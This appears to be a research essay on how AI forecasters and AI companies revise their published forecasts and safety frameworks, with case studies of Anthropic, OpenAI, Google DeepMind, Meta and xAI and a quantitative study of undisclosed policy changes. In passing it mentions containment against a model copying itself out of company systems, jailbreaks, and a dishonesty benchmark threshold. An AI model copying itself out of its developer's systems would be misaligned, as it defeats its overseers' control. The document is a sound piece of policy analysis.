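By January 2026, people were confused enough about AI Futures Project's views that the group published a history of them. The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had all compared the old modal year with the new model's output. The group called this comparison wrong but "tricky", since it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months, a delay of two to three years. Measuring from the 2027 mode instead adds a year to that delay.

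The newspapers had also used a third kind of figure, which the group calls the arrival date with median parameters. The group gets it by setting every input to its middle value and running the model once. A median arrival date instead comes from running the model many times with different inputs, and is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. The two can differ significantly, so a page that switches from one to the other will show a new date even if the forecaster's opinion hasn't changed.

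The history is candid, but nobody could score it. It gives Kokotajlo's median as 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The 2018 figure is a guess based on a forecast Kokotajlo had entered on the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 30% probability that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. The November 2020 figure comes from a remark about when the world would pass a "point of no return", and the November 2023 figure comes from an estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. These are different questions, and a forecaster could reasonably give different dates for them on the same day. Lifland had also forgotten the reasons for two changes in Lifland's own median, although both were from 2024.

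### The dated updates of 2026

The group's more recent updates are much easier to follow. It tentatively planned to publish one every quarter, and the posts of 2 April, 16 August and 10 November 2026 are all dated and compare the new forecasts with earlier ones. The January history now opens with a note referring readers to the April update.

The August post helped the group identify a large miss. In November, Lifland and colleagues used estimates from METR to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress to about 1.7 times its historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. If the 1.7 figure is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92 and a logarithmic score of at least 3.2. METR's range was wide, so the true speed-up may have been smaller.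 But the November post links to the 16 August version of Kokotajlo's forecast, so anyone can repeat the comparison when better estimates arrive.

### Platforms and public edit histories

Forecasting platforms prevent most of these problems by keeping the record themselves. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities on a shared question, and the site stores each entry with its time. A new forecast applies from that moment on, and the old one stays in the record. For yes-or-no questions, one of the site's measures is the baseline score, a rescaled logarithmic score:

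$$S = 100 \times (1 + \log_2 r)$$

Higher scores are better here. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and complete certainty in the right answer scores 100. Metaculus averages the score over the life of the question, counting any time before a user's first forecast as zero. The forecaster who gave 70% for eight months and 30% for four would score about −74 for the first period and +49 for the second, for a time-weighted average of −33. If the forecaster had overwritten the 70% on an editable page, a reader would find only the 30% and calculate +49.

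A stored probability is of little use without the wording that the user answered, and that wording is harder to protect. Metaculus staff sometimes have to clarify a question after people have begun to forecast on it, which can help some users and hurt others. They normally explain the change in the question or its comments. If a question turns out to be too ambiguous, they can annul it, so nobody gets a score.

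Forecasting platforms also keep a record for people who publish their main forecasts elsewhere. Two of the oldest figures in the AI Futures Project's history come from Metaculus. One is Kokotajlo's from 2018, and the other is a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI" that Lifland entered in 2020. Lifland had no record of a forecast for full artificial general intelligence from that time.

A wiki can do something similar for longer texts. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of the technology, publishes its findings on a wiki with a public log of changes. The log shows that a user called katjagrace added 123 bytes to the page on the group's 2023 expert survey at 18:22 on 29 July 2025. Readers can't judge from the log alone whether an edit mattered, since changing "will" to "may" would appear as a loss of one byte. But they can open the old revisions and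 compare them, so they don't need the editor to have written an honest summary.

Both systems depend on an operator that could in principle alter its own database. Forecasters who don't want to rely on an operator, or aren't ready to reveal a prediction, can publish a hash of it, a short fingerprint that readers can later use to check whether the text has changed.

### Is frequent updating a problem?

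Forecasters may object that this much record-keeping penalizes them for changing their minds, which good forecasters do often. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* suggests that the ability to adjust a model over time may be the best feature of model-based forecasts.

But when the record is complete, useful updates improve a forecaster's score. In the example of the company that doesn't publish its weights, a forecaster who stays at 70% all year scores 0.49. Moving to 30% after eight months improves the score to 0.36, and moving after four months improves it to 0.22. Readers can give credit for the earlier change only if they know when it happened. If they see only the final 30%, every forecaster who ended the year there gets 0.09, including one who waited until the last day of December.

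Time-weighting is harder to apply to a blog than to a platform. A blog post has no official closing date, and a forecaster who has not mentioned a prediction for a year may no longer believe it. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland updated the two models in May 2025 but left the overall forecast as it was in April. By July, Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. A scorer who assumed that everything on the page was still Lifland's view would have been wrong. Forecasters can avoid this by putting a "last reviewed" date beside each number, even when the number hasn't changed.

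Damage to a forecaster's reputation is a more serious worry. The AI Futures Project got misleading headlines when it published later dates, and a forecaster who had quietly overwritten the earlier dates might have avoided the attention. Probably nothing can remove that temptation completely. But the newspapers' main mistake was comparing a mode with a median, which they would have been less likely to do if the group had published its old and new medians side by side from the beginning.

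## How editing a safety policy changes what a company can be held to

A company writes the safety policy that it is judged by. The policy isn't tested against an outcome outside its author's control, as a forecast eventually is, so a company that lowers the standard before it acts can pass a review that it would have failed a month earlier.

### From promise to apparent compliance

In the invented policy on outside testing, the company promises in March that an outside laboratory "will" test each new model before release. Because of that promise, a safety researcher takes a job at the company and a legislator puts off a bill on outside testing. In May the company changes "will" to "may", and in June it releases a model that no outside laboratory has tested. A reviewer who reads the policy in July correctly concludes that the company followed it.

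The company can keep the researcher, avoid the bill and never pay for the test, all without anyone lying. The reviewer would notice only by comparing the release with the text people had relied on in March, but a compliance review naturally starts from the text in force when the model came out.

An unnoticed edit leaves no visible violation and gives no warning. A company that breaks its promise without editing it leaves much clearer evidence. Gallagher classes xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 as ignoring the rules, and anyone could see the problem at the time by comparing the model's score with xAI's own limit. If a company instead announces in May that it is dropping the test, the July review will still find compliance, but the researcher can object or resign before the release, and the legislator can revive the bill.

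Companies therefore have a reason to edit any rule they expect to break. They can still do it honestly, as Anthropic did in a small case in October 2024. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. In the same announcement, it said that the new version of its policy extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had led to rushed testing. Someone who read only the new policy would not know that Anthropic had missed a deadline.

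### How the promise to define ASL-4 disappeared

A more serious case concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The policy matched precautions to risk through AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In the first version, from September 2023, ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, quotes the company's promise to "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The definition was to include capability thresholds, which state what a model would have to be able to do, and "warning sign evaluations", which are tests to show that a model is getting close. Settling these in advance means a company doesn't have to write the rules for a dangerous model when it already has one to sell.

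Anthropic withdrew this promise in stages. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards instead of a class of models. Anthropic now said it would add thresholds for ASL-4 and test against them before *deploying* a model that needed ASL-3, rather than before *training* one, as it had originally promised. It also stopped specifying tests in advance. In the changelog, it explained that preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. That explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic didn't mention ASL-4 in the entry.

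Other changes in version 2.0 were harder to find. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the two texts, found that the policy had moved from "containment" to security alone. Containment also includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's systems.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic also wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic disclosed this change clearly, but on page 18 of a PDF. The summary on its website mentioned the new promise and left out the one it replaced.

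| Version | Effective | What Anthropic had to do about ASL-4 | Where a reader could learn of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Define thresholds and warning-sign evaluations before training an ASL-3 model | Not applicable |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Set thresholds and test against them before deploying an ASL-3 model | A general changelog entry about preset tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Reconsider all thresholds when upgrading safeguards, and test against any higher ones | The changelog, but not the website's summary |
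| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | The same | Not applicable |

### The insider footnote

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. It changed a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard, which concerns the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

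Before the change, Anthropic said that it would mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Afterwards, it promised to mitigate only "basic" insider risk, and excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone working for a state. The new footnote counts insiders as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the model, although the main text still listed "internal employees" among the thieves it was meant to stop.

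Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and the company thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, meaning prompting that gets around the model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. However, the risk may not be small even if few employees could do it, because a single thief could give large numbers of people an unguarded model by posting the weights online.

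The changelog entry identified the commitment and the direction of the change, so the revision was not silent. But the entry omitted the new definition of "sophisticated", and the website called the change "a minor revision", so a careful reader of both could easily have underestimated it.

The edit may have brought the text into line with what Anthropic's security staff had been building all along. Karnofsky later acknowledged that people had understood the standard differently, and that some expected it to stop even technical staff with authorised access, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Matching the text to the work would make the policy more honest but less useful to outsiders, because they can't tell that safeguards fall short if the company adjusts the standard to fit them.

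### Disclosed but still unseen

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it activated the ASL-3 protections because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests. It called this a precaution and said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Version 2.2 of its policy, available that day, left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update and did not require warning-sign evaluations in advance, though its changelog recorded that Anthropic had dropped that commitment in March. A reviewer checking Anthropic's conduct against the 2023 text would have found a promise it had not kept.

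Obsolete compared the release with the 2023 text and asked Anthropic about the difference. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision and to the old versions on the company's website. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. That was true, but as Obsolete replied, the warning-sign evaluations were still missing. The practical loss was probably modest, since Anthropic did assess the model against the higher thresholds. But outsiders no longer had a public statement, made before the results came in, of which results would count as a warning.

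Obsolete also corrected its own account, adding a note at the top of the article that Anthropic's version history did not highlight the change, but that a redline linked on the same page discussed it. A commenter pointed out that the change was in the policy's changelog too. The note is undated and does not include the original wording, so readers can't tell exactly what the article first said about the disclosure.

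The correction changes the charge against Anthropic, because the company had disclosed the change and the old versions were available. But a journalist who was writing about this promise and had asked the company about it still described the disclosure incompletely at first. A customer or legislator with less time would have had little chance of getting it right. Anthropic could have prevented this by adding one sentence to the website's summary.

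The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could update the policy at any time. The chief executive and a designated safety officer must propose each change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. This procedure limits who can weaken the policy, but it doesn't give outsiders much warning. Anthropic promised to publish a new version before it took effect but didn't say how long before.

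### Other companies and other pages

Four shorter cases show how much the quality of disclosure varies.

OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses when it rewrote the rules for its customers on 10 January 2024. The new rules were shorter and still banned developing weapons, and the company said the rewrite made them clearer. A customer helping an army with its logistics might have broken the old rules but not the new ones.

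From 2018, Google's AI Principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025 and published a post about the updated principles the same day, but the post did not explicitly say that the weapons pledge was gone. The original 2018 post stayed online with a note linking to the new principles, so readers could compare the two.

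In March 2025 The Midas Project reported that Anthropic had removed its 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House from its website. Anthropic had not announced the removal, but said when asked that it still stood by the commitments. Version 2.1 of its safety policy supports this, since it cited them at the end of that month. Readers had no other reliable way to find out whether the commitments still held. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the government created no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept these promises. They gathered their evidence from the companies' own publications, and found that companies often take documents down from their websites.

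OpenAI did much more to explain its revision of April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a version number and a date, and OpenAI announced it the same day in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). However, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models with extra training for a particular purpose) and for leaving this off its list of changes. Fortune (2025) quoted his complaint that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a separate reading of the framework, also warns that the list is incomplete and shouldn't be used as a changelog. The omission matters because extra training can remove a model's safeguards, so a test of the original model may not reveal what a customer's version can do.

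| Revision | Dated | Announced | Itemised | Where the earlier text is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies, January 2024 | Yes | Yes, as a clarification | No | Outside archives |
| Google's AI Principles, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Google's own 2018 post |
| Anthropic's page on White House commitments, March 2025 | No | No | No | Outside copies |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.1, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | In the changelog, but not the website's summary | Anthropic's website |
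| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | At least one outside archive |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the key definition | Anthropic's website |

An outside copy can be incomplete. The AGORA archive holds the 2023 framework, OpenAI (2023), as plain text, with a warning that footnotes and tables may be missing. A similar copy of Anthropic's policy could have omitted the insider change, which Anthropic made in a footnote.

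### An openly argued retreat

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026 and argued for it in public. Earlier versions of its policy began with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped this commitment, and with it the implied promise to pause.

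*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the revised policy. Anthropic still commits to its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It now presents stronger measures, such as security against theft by a state, as recommendations for the whole industry. The company also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they could pose significant extra risks.

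Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had complained that the old policy pressured Anthropic to conclude that its models were safe. He also objected that some of the policy's goals were out of reach. The company's leaders thought that models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models' weights from state-backed thieves by then without something close to a pause, possibly for years. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead.

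Karnofsky did not expect a pause to alert others to danger either. A company can be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could not rule out the risk, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky also wanted to change the policy before a particular model forced a decision, because other companies would learn from a last-minute change that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

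Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. In their analysis, Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and used an escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. However, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also object that Anthropic will mostly report on itself.

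The escape clause made the old promise to pause weaker than it looked. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 the company used a footnote to extend this exception to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. The changelog for that version does not mention the wider clause. Many people still thought the pause was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. Part of what looked like a sudden retreat in 2026 had therefore been in the policy for 16 months.

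Critics see the episode as proof that voluntary promises don't survive competition. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Gallagher thinks the requirements were sound but failed because they applied only to Anthropic, and that outsiders should therefore write minimum standards for every company. Karnofsky agrees that one company can't keep the risk low by itself, but disagrees about what Anthropic should have done in the meantime.

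Anthropic did not fully explain even this revision. Williams and Freund note that it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without giving a reason. Its version list also has no redline for 3.0, although it has redlines for 2.2 and the three versions after 3.0. Readers can still compare the full texts, because Anthropic kept the old ones online.

### Should a policy change as knowledge grows?

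The usual defence of these edits is that companies are learning. A policy written in 2023 will contain mistakes, and a company that can't correct them will waste effort on tests that no longer measure anything useful. Revisions can also add obligations. For instance, in version 3.2 of its policy, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

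This defence can even justify late changes. A company learns the most about a model's risks shortly before release, so an honest company will sometimes discover at the last minute that a rule is too strict. But a company that wants to ship will also tend to conclude this at the last minute, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

One test of a revision is what the company learned between the two versions. Anthropic could point to a year's experience of rushed evaluations when it extended its testing interval, but it cited no new finding when it narrowed the insider footnote. It instead made a general argument about how weapons threats and theft work, which it could have made in October 2024. The argument may still be right, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic made the change when it did.

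Companies could remove much of the suspicion by publishing a weaker rule some weeks before it takes effect and inviting comments. They could also apply the old rule to any model already in testing. A comment period for every edit would be impractical, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, less than five months after 3.0. Requiring one only for changes that weaken a commitment would be more manageable, although companies would argue about which changes do.

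Anthropic used the word "commit" in the original text, rather than calling the policy a plan, and benefited from the trust that came with that word. It would therefore be less convincing for the company to argue that it published a plan, with a procedure for amending it, and that nobody should treat a plan as a promise.

### Does criticism deter promises?

If critics attack every retreat from a commitment, companies may promise less in the first place. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if it had been clear how hard it would be to revise. This is one person's account, but he helped write the policy.

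Vague promises are hard to check. Wang and colleagues found the White House commitments too loosely worded to show what would count as keeping them, so they had to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. A company with a policy that vague can retreat from it with little risk of embarrassment, because nobody can establish that it has done so.

Outsiders have little reason to believe a company's promise unless withdrawing it would hurt the company's reputation. But an open withdrawal is much easier to criticise than one left out of a changelog, so a company that explains itself can lose more of its reputation than one that doesn't.

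Critics can reduce this problem by judging the change separately from how the company disclosed it. In April 2025, for example, Adler objected to the missing line about fine-tuned models but was "overall happy" that OpenAI had updated its framework, and acknowledged in a remark quoted by Fortune that the work "wasn't strictly required".

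## How often safety frameworks change without a full account

Critics usually find an undisclosed change because they already care about the commitment, so a list of known cases can't show how common such changes are. Zhu made the first systematic measurement by comparing versions of the frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what changed. The companies left out 30% of material changes and described another 34% too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed. When they altered an existing commitment, they usually weakened it.

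### The frameworks in the study

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety. Zhu collected every public version that could be found, along with the changelog, redline or announcement for each revision. The collection has 43 framework files and nine related documents, such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Most came from the companies' websites, and 14 came from the Internet Archive.

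Seven of the companies had released more than one labelled version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. The main results come from 12 of those pairs. Four of the 12 are from xAI, which published no account of any revision, so only the other eight can be used to judge how completely a company described its changes.

Of the seven pairs outside the main results, five are Anthropic revisions with a redline, which Zhu treated as fully disclosed. The other two are Google DeepMind's first revision and Anthropic's move from version 2.0 to 2.1, which dropped its promise to define ASL-4 evaluations in advance. The figures below therefore exclude one of the best-known retreats from a safety commitment.

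### Deciding what counts as a change

The study counts *commitments*, meaning statements that bind a company to a practice, however weakly. A present-tense sentence such as "we test every model" counts as a full-strength commitment, because in a policy it describes a standing practice. For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the later one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. A second pass added commitments that appeared only in the later version. The 12 pairs of versions produced 710 entries.

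A change is material if it alters at least one of six features of a commitment. Suppose the invented policy on outside testing also says that the company will publish the laboratory's results and hold back any model that fails. Each of these edits would be material:

| Feature | Example of a material change |
|---|---|
| Scope | The laboratory tests only the company's most capable model |
| Threshold or trigger | The laboratory tests a model only if the company's own tests raise concerns |
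| Actor | The company's staff do the test instead of an outside laboratory |
| Strength of obligation | The laboratory "may" test each model, where the policy used to say "will" |
| Disclosure | The company publishes a summary instead of the results |
| Consequence | A model that fails gets a review instead of being held back |

Strength of obligation has four levels. "Must", "will" and "commit to" are at the top, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Changing "will" to "may" therefore lowers the obligation by two levels. Deleting an item from a list introduced by "including" is material, but deleting one introduced by "for example" is not, because the item only illustrated the commitment.

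Each material change then gets one of three codes. If the company writes that "outside testing is now optional", the change is *announced*. If it writes that it has "refined our approach to outside testing", the change is *partially announced*, because readers learn which commitment changed but not how. If it mentions only "improvements throughout", or something unrelated, the change is *silent*. A company can also announce several changes together if it says whether they made the commitments stronger or weaker.

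### The silent revision rate

Zhu's measure is the share of material changes that a company did not disclose. If $M$ is the number of material changes, $S$ the number that are silent and $P$ the number that are partially announced, then

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it made 42 material changes. It announced 18 fully, 14 partially, and 10 not at all. The lenient rate, which counts only the 10 silent changes, is therefore 10/42, or 24%. The strict rate also counts the 14 partially announced changes, which raises it to 24/42, or 57%.

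The eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which 134 are partially announced and 118 are silent. The strict rate counts both groups and is 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 118/392, or 30%.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
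| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

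Companies were least open about governance commitments, such as who approves a decision (a strict rate of 78%), and most open about which risks they test for (46%). The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before 1 January 2026, when California began requiring companies to justify material changes, and 67% for the five since. Eight revisions are too few to say whether the law made a difference.

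The pooled rate excludes xAI, the least open company, because it published no account of its changes, so publishing nothing does not count against it. xAI made 88 material changes across its four revisions. Counting them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% (340/480) and the lenient rate to 43%. Including Anthropic's redlined revisions would lower both rates. The 64% therefore applies only to companies that describe their changes in prose or a list.

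### Four coded changes

These four examples show what the codes mean in practice:

| Company | Earlier text | Later text | What the company told readers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | It had "sharpened" its capability levels | Partially announced |
| OpenAI | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Nothing about this commitment | Silent |
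| Meta | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Both phrases, in the changelog | Announced |
| xAI | "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" | A general standard for acceptable risk, with "a margin of security" | Nothing about the revision | No account |

Google DeepMind made three edits to one sentence of its framework. By the study's own rule on examples, deleting "e.g. 2x" would not be material, since the number only illustrated the threshold. Replacing the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates" is material, because nobody can calculate an acceleration without knowing what to compare it with. The third edit narrowed the level from a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to one that "has been used" for this. A model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody had yet used that way, would have reached the old level but would not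 reach the new one. This third edit may be the most important, although Zhu's discussion concentrates on the missing number.

How a change is coded can depend on which new passage is matched with the old one. Zhu first coded OpenAI's promise of external access as removed, and later as weakened, after deciding that a clause on third-party evaluation had replaced it. The change is silent under either coding. Under the new framework, OpenAI will have outsiders test its safeguards if it considers this necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available", a condition that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes.

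Meta disclosed its change very clearly, but the change is hard to classify. Under the old rule, Meta would not release models it rated as high-risk and would reduce their risk to moderate. The new rule allows release after mitigation, but only with "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack. Zhu flagged the change as both a strengthening and a weakening and, following the codebook, counted it as a weakening. Meta was much less open about the rest of the revision, fully announcing only 27 of 81 changes.

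xAI's change had practical consequences, since Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded the old limit. But it does not enter the silent revision rate at all.

### Lists, prose and redlines

Companies that published an itemised list left 61% of changes undisclosed on the strict reading, compared with 70% for those that used prose. Zhu used a permutation test to check whether this gap could be due to chance. Three of the eight accounts are in prose, so the test applied the prose label to each of the 56 possible sets of three. The gap was at least as large as the real one in 13% of these sets, which is too many to conclude that companies disclose more when they use lists.

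Longer accounts don't seem to help either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was 14,274 words long, and its strict rate was 67%. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long, and its strict rate was 48%, the lowest in the study.

Zhu argues that the number of separate items listed matters more than the number of words. The rank correlation with the strict rate is −0.58 for items and −0.24 for words, where −1 would mean that a company with more items or words always had a lower rate. But a company that makes more changes has more to list, and the correlation for items weakens to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes. The study therefore offers little evidence that a more detailed list, relative to the size of the revision, leaves less out.

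Anthropic published a long explanation when it updated its safety framework from version 2.2 to 3.0, but it fully announced only 28 of the 86 material changes. It partially announced 31 and did not mention 27. Of the 86 changes, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 added something new.

In one silent change, Anthropic stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It only partially announced another change, to when it would test its models. Under the old rule, Anthropic had to fully assess its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with training efficiency), or after six months of further fine-tuning and similar improvements. It announced that it would publish risk reports every three to six months, but not that it was dropping the fourfold trigger.

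The coding was generous to Anthropic in places. For example, the company dropped a promise to delete model weights "in the security context". Zhu counted this change as announced because Anthropic had explained that it was giving up its hardest unilateral commitments as a group. Few readers would have guessed that the group included deleting weights, so a stricter coder could get a rate above 67%.

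A redline avoids this problem because software can mark every edit, whatever the company thinks is worth mentioning. To measure the difference, Zhu traced all 61 commitments through Anthropic's update from version 3.0 to 3.1. Of these, 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new. The redline showed all five material changes. Anthropic's changelog and version history entry described three of them, referred vaguely to a fourth and omitted the fifth. Without the redline, the strict rate would have been 40% and the lenient rate 20%.

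Even with the redline, Anthropic never said whether two of the rules had become stricter or looser, so readers had to compare the old and new wording to find out. Zhu still gives every redlined revision a rate of zero, but acknowledges that this is partly circular.

### Are companies quieter about weakening a commitment?

Across all 12 pairs, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of these, or 75%, they weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Leaving out any one company gives a share between 67% and 78%. Changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others count as weakenings, and excluding them reduces the share to 70%.

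However, the 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 230 of 479 changes, or 48%. Some additions are probably too vague to strengthen anything, so the true share may be between 48% and 75%. The study shows that companies usually weaken an old commitment when they change it, but not that their frameworks became weaker overall.

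Companies also disclosed weakenings less completely than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%) and 62% of new commitments. The gap was widest in Google DeepMind's version 3.1, where the company fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is structural secrecy, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how specialisation keeps anyone in an organisation from seeing the whole picture. The people who write a changelog list the changes they meant to make and leave out others they never noticed. This should produce gaps in the record, but not gaps that tend to favour the company. The other is decoupling, in which an organisation presents outsiders with a structure that differs from what it actually does. Decoupling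 would make unflattering changes less visible, and Zhu thinks it fits the results better.

This conclusion depends heavily on the strict reading. On the lenient reading, which counts a change as silent only if the company left it out of its account entirely, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.74). Companies were more often vague about weakenings, partially announcing 37% of them compared with 22% of strengthenings. Vagueness about weakenings is still a problem for readers, but it is weaker evidence of decoupling than omitting them would be.

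The strict gap is also less certain than a p-value of 0.022 would normally indicate. The test treats every change as independent, but changes in the same revision come from the same company and are covered by the same account. Zhu rejects the same kind of test for this reason when comparing lists with prose. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs, which supports the gap, but four of those seven pairs contain four or fewer strengthenings each, so coding one change differently could alter the comparison.

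### Files replaced under the same label

The silent revision rate counts only changes between versions with different labels, so it leaves out files replaced under the same label. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them harmless. Anthropic replaced two files, adding a link in one and dropping a line from the table of contents in the other. Google DeepMind corrected a contributor's surname in one file and added a page about a corrected link in another. OpenAI fixed punctuation, and Microsoft fixed text that had not displayed properly.

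xAI's edit was slightly more interesting. Within two days of the date on its August 2025 framework, it removed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from a list of organisations with which it had identified topics for its biological-weapons filter. Magic, a developer of coding models, updated the test scores that it had used to justify one of its thresholds. Neither change was material under the study's rules.

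Zhu describes two of the nine re-uploads as material in the main text, but the appendix places both material differences in one file, Meta's second copy of version 1.1. One change narrowed the set of models the framework covers, and the other altered the trigger for withholding a model. So only one of the nine files changed materially, but the changes affected two of the most important parts of Meta's policy. Nine is a minimum, because outsiders can detect a replacement only if both files survive.

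### How reliable the figures are

A Claude language model from Anthropic first coded all 710 entries, following a written codebook. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and checked a sample of the rest. The same model coded the entries three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model then coded the disputed entries without access to the earlier decisions, which led to 37 further corrections.

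These checks lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly because changes first coded as silent were recoded as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because it counts both codes as undisclosed.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 entries. Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

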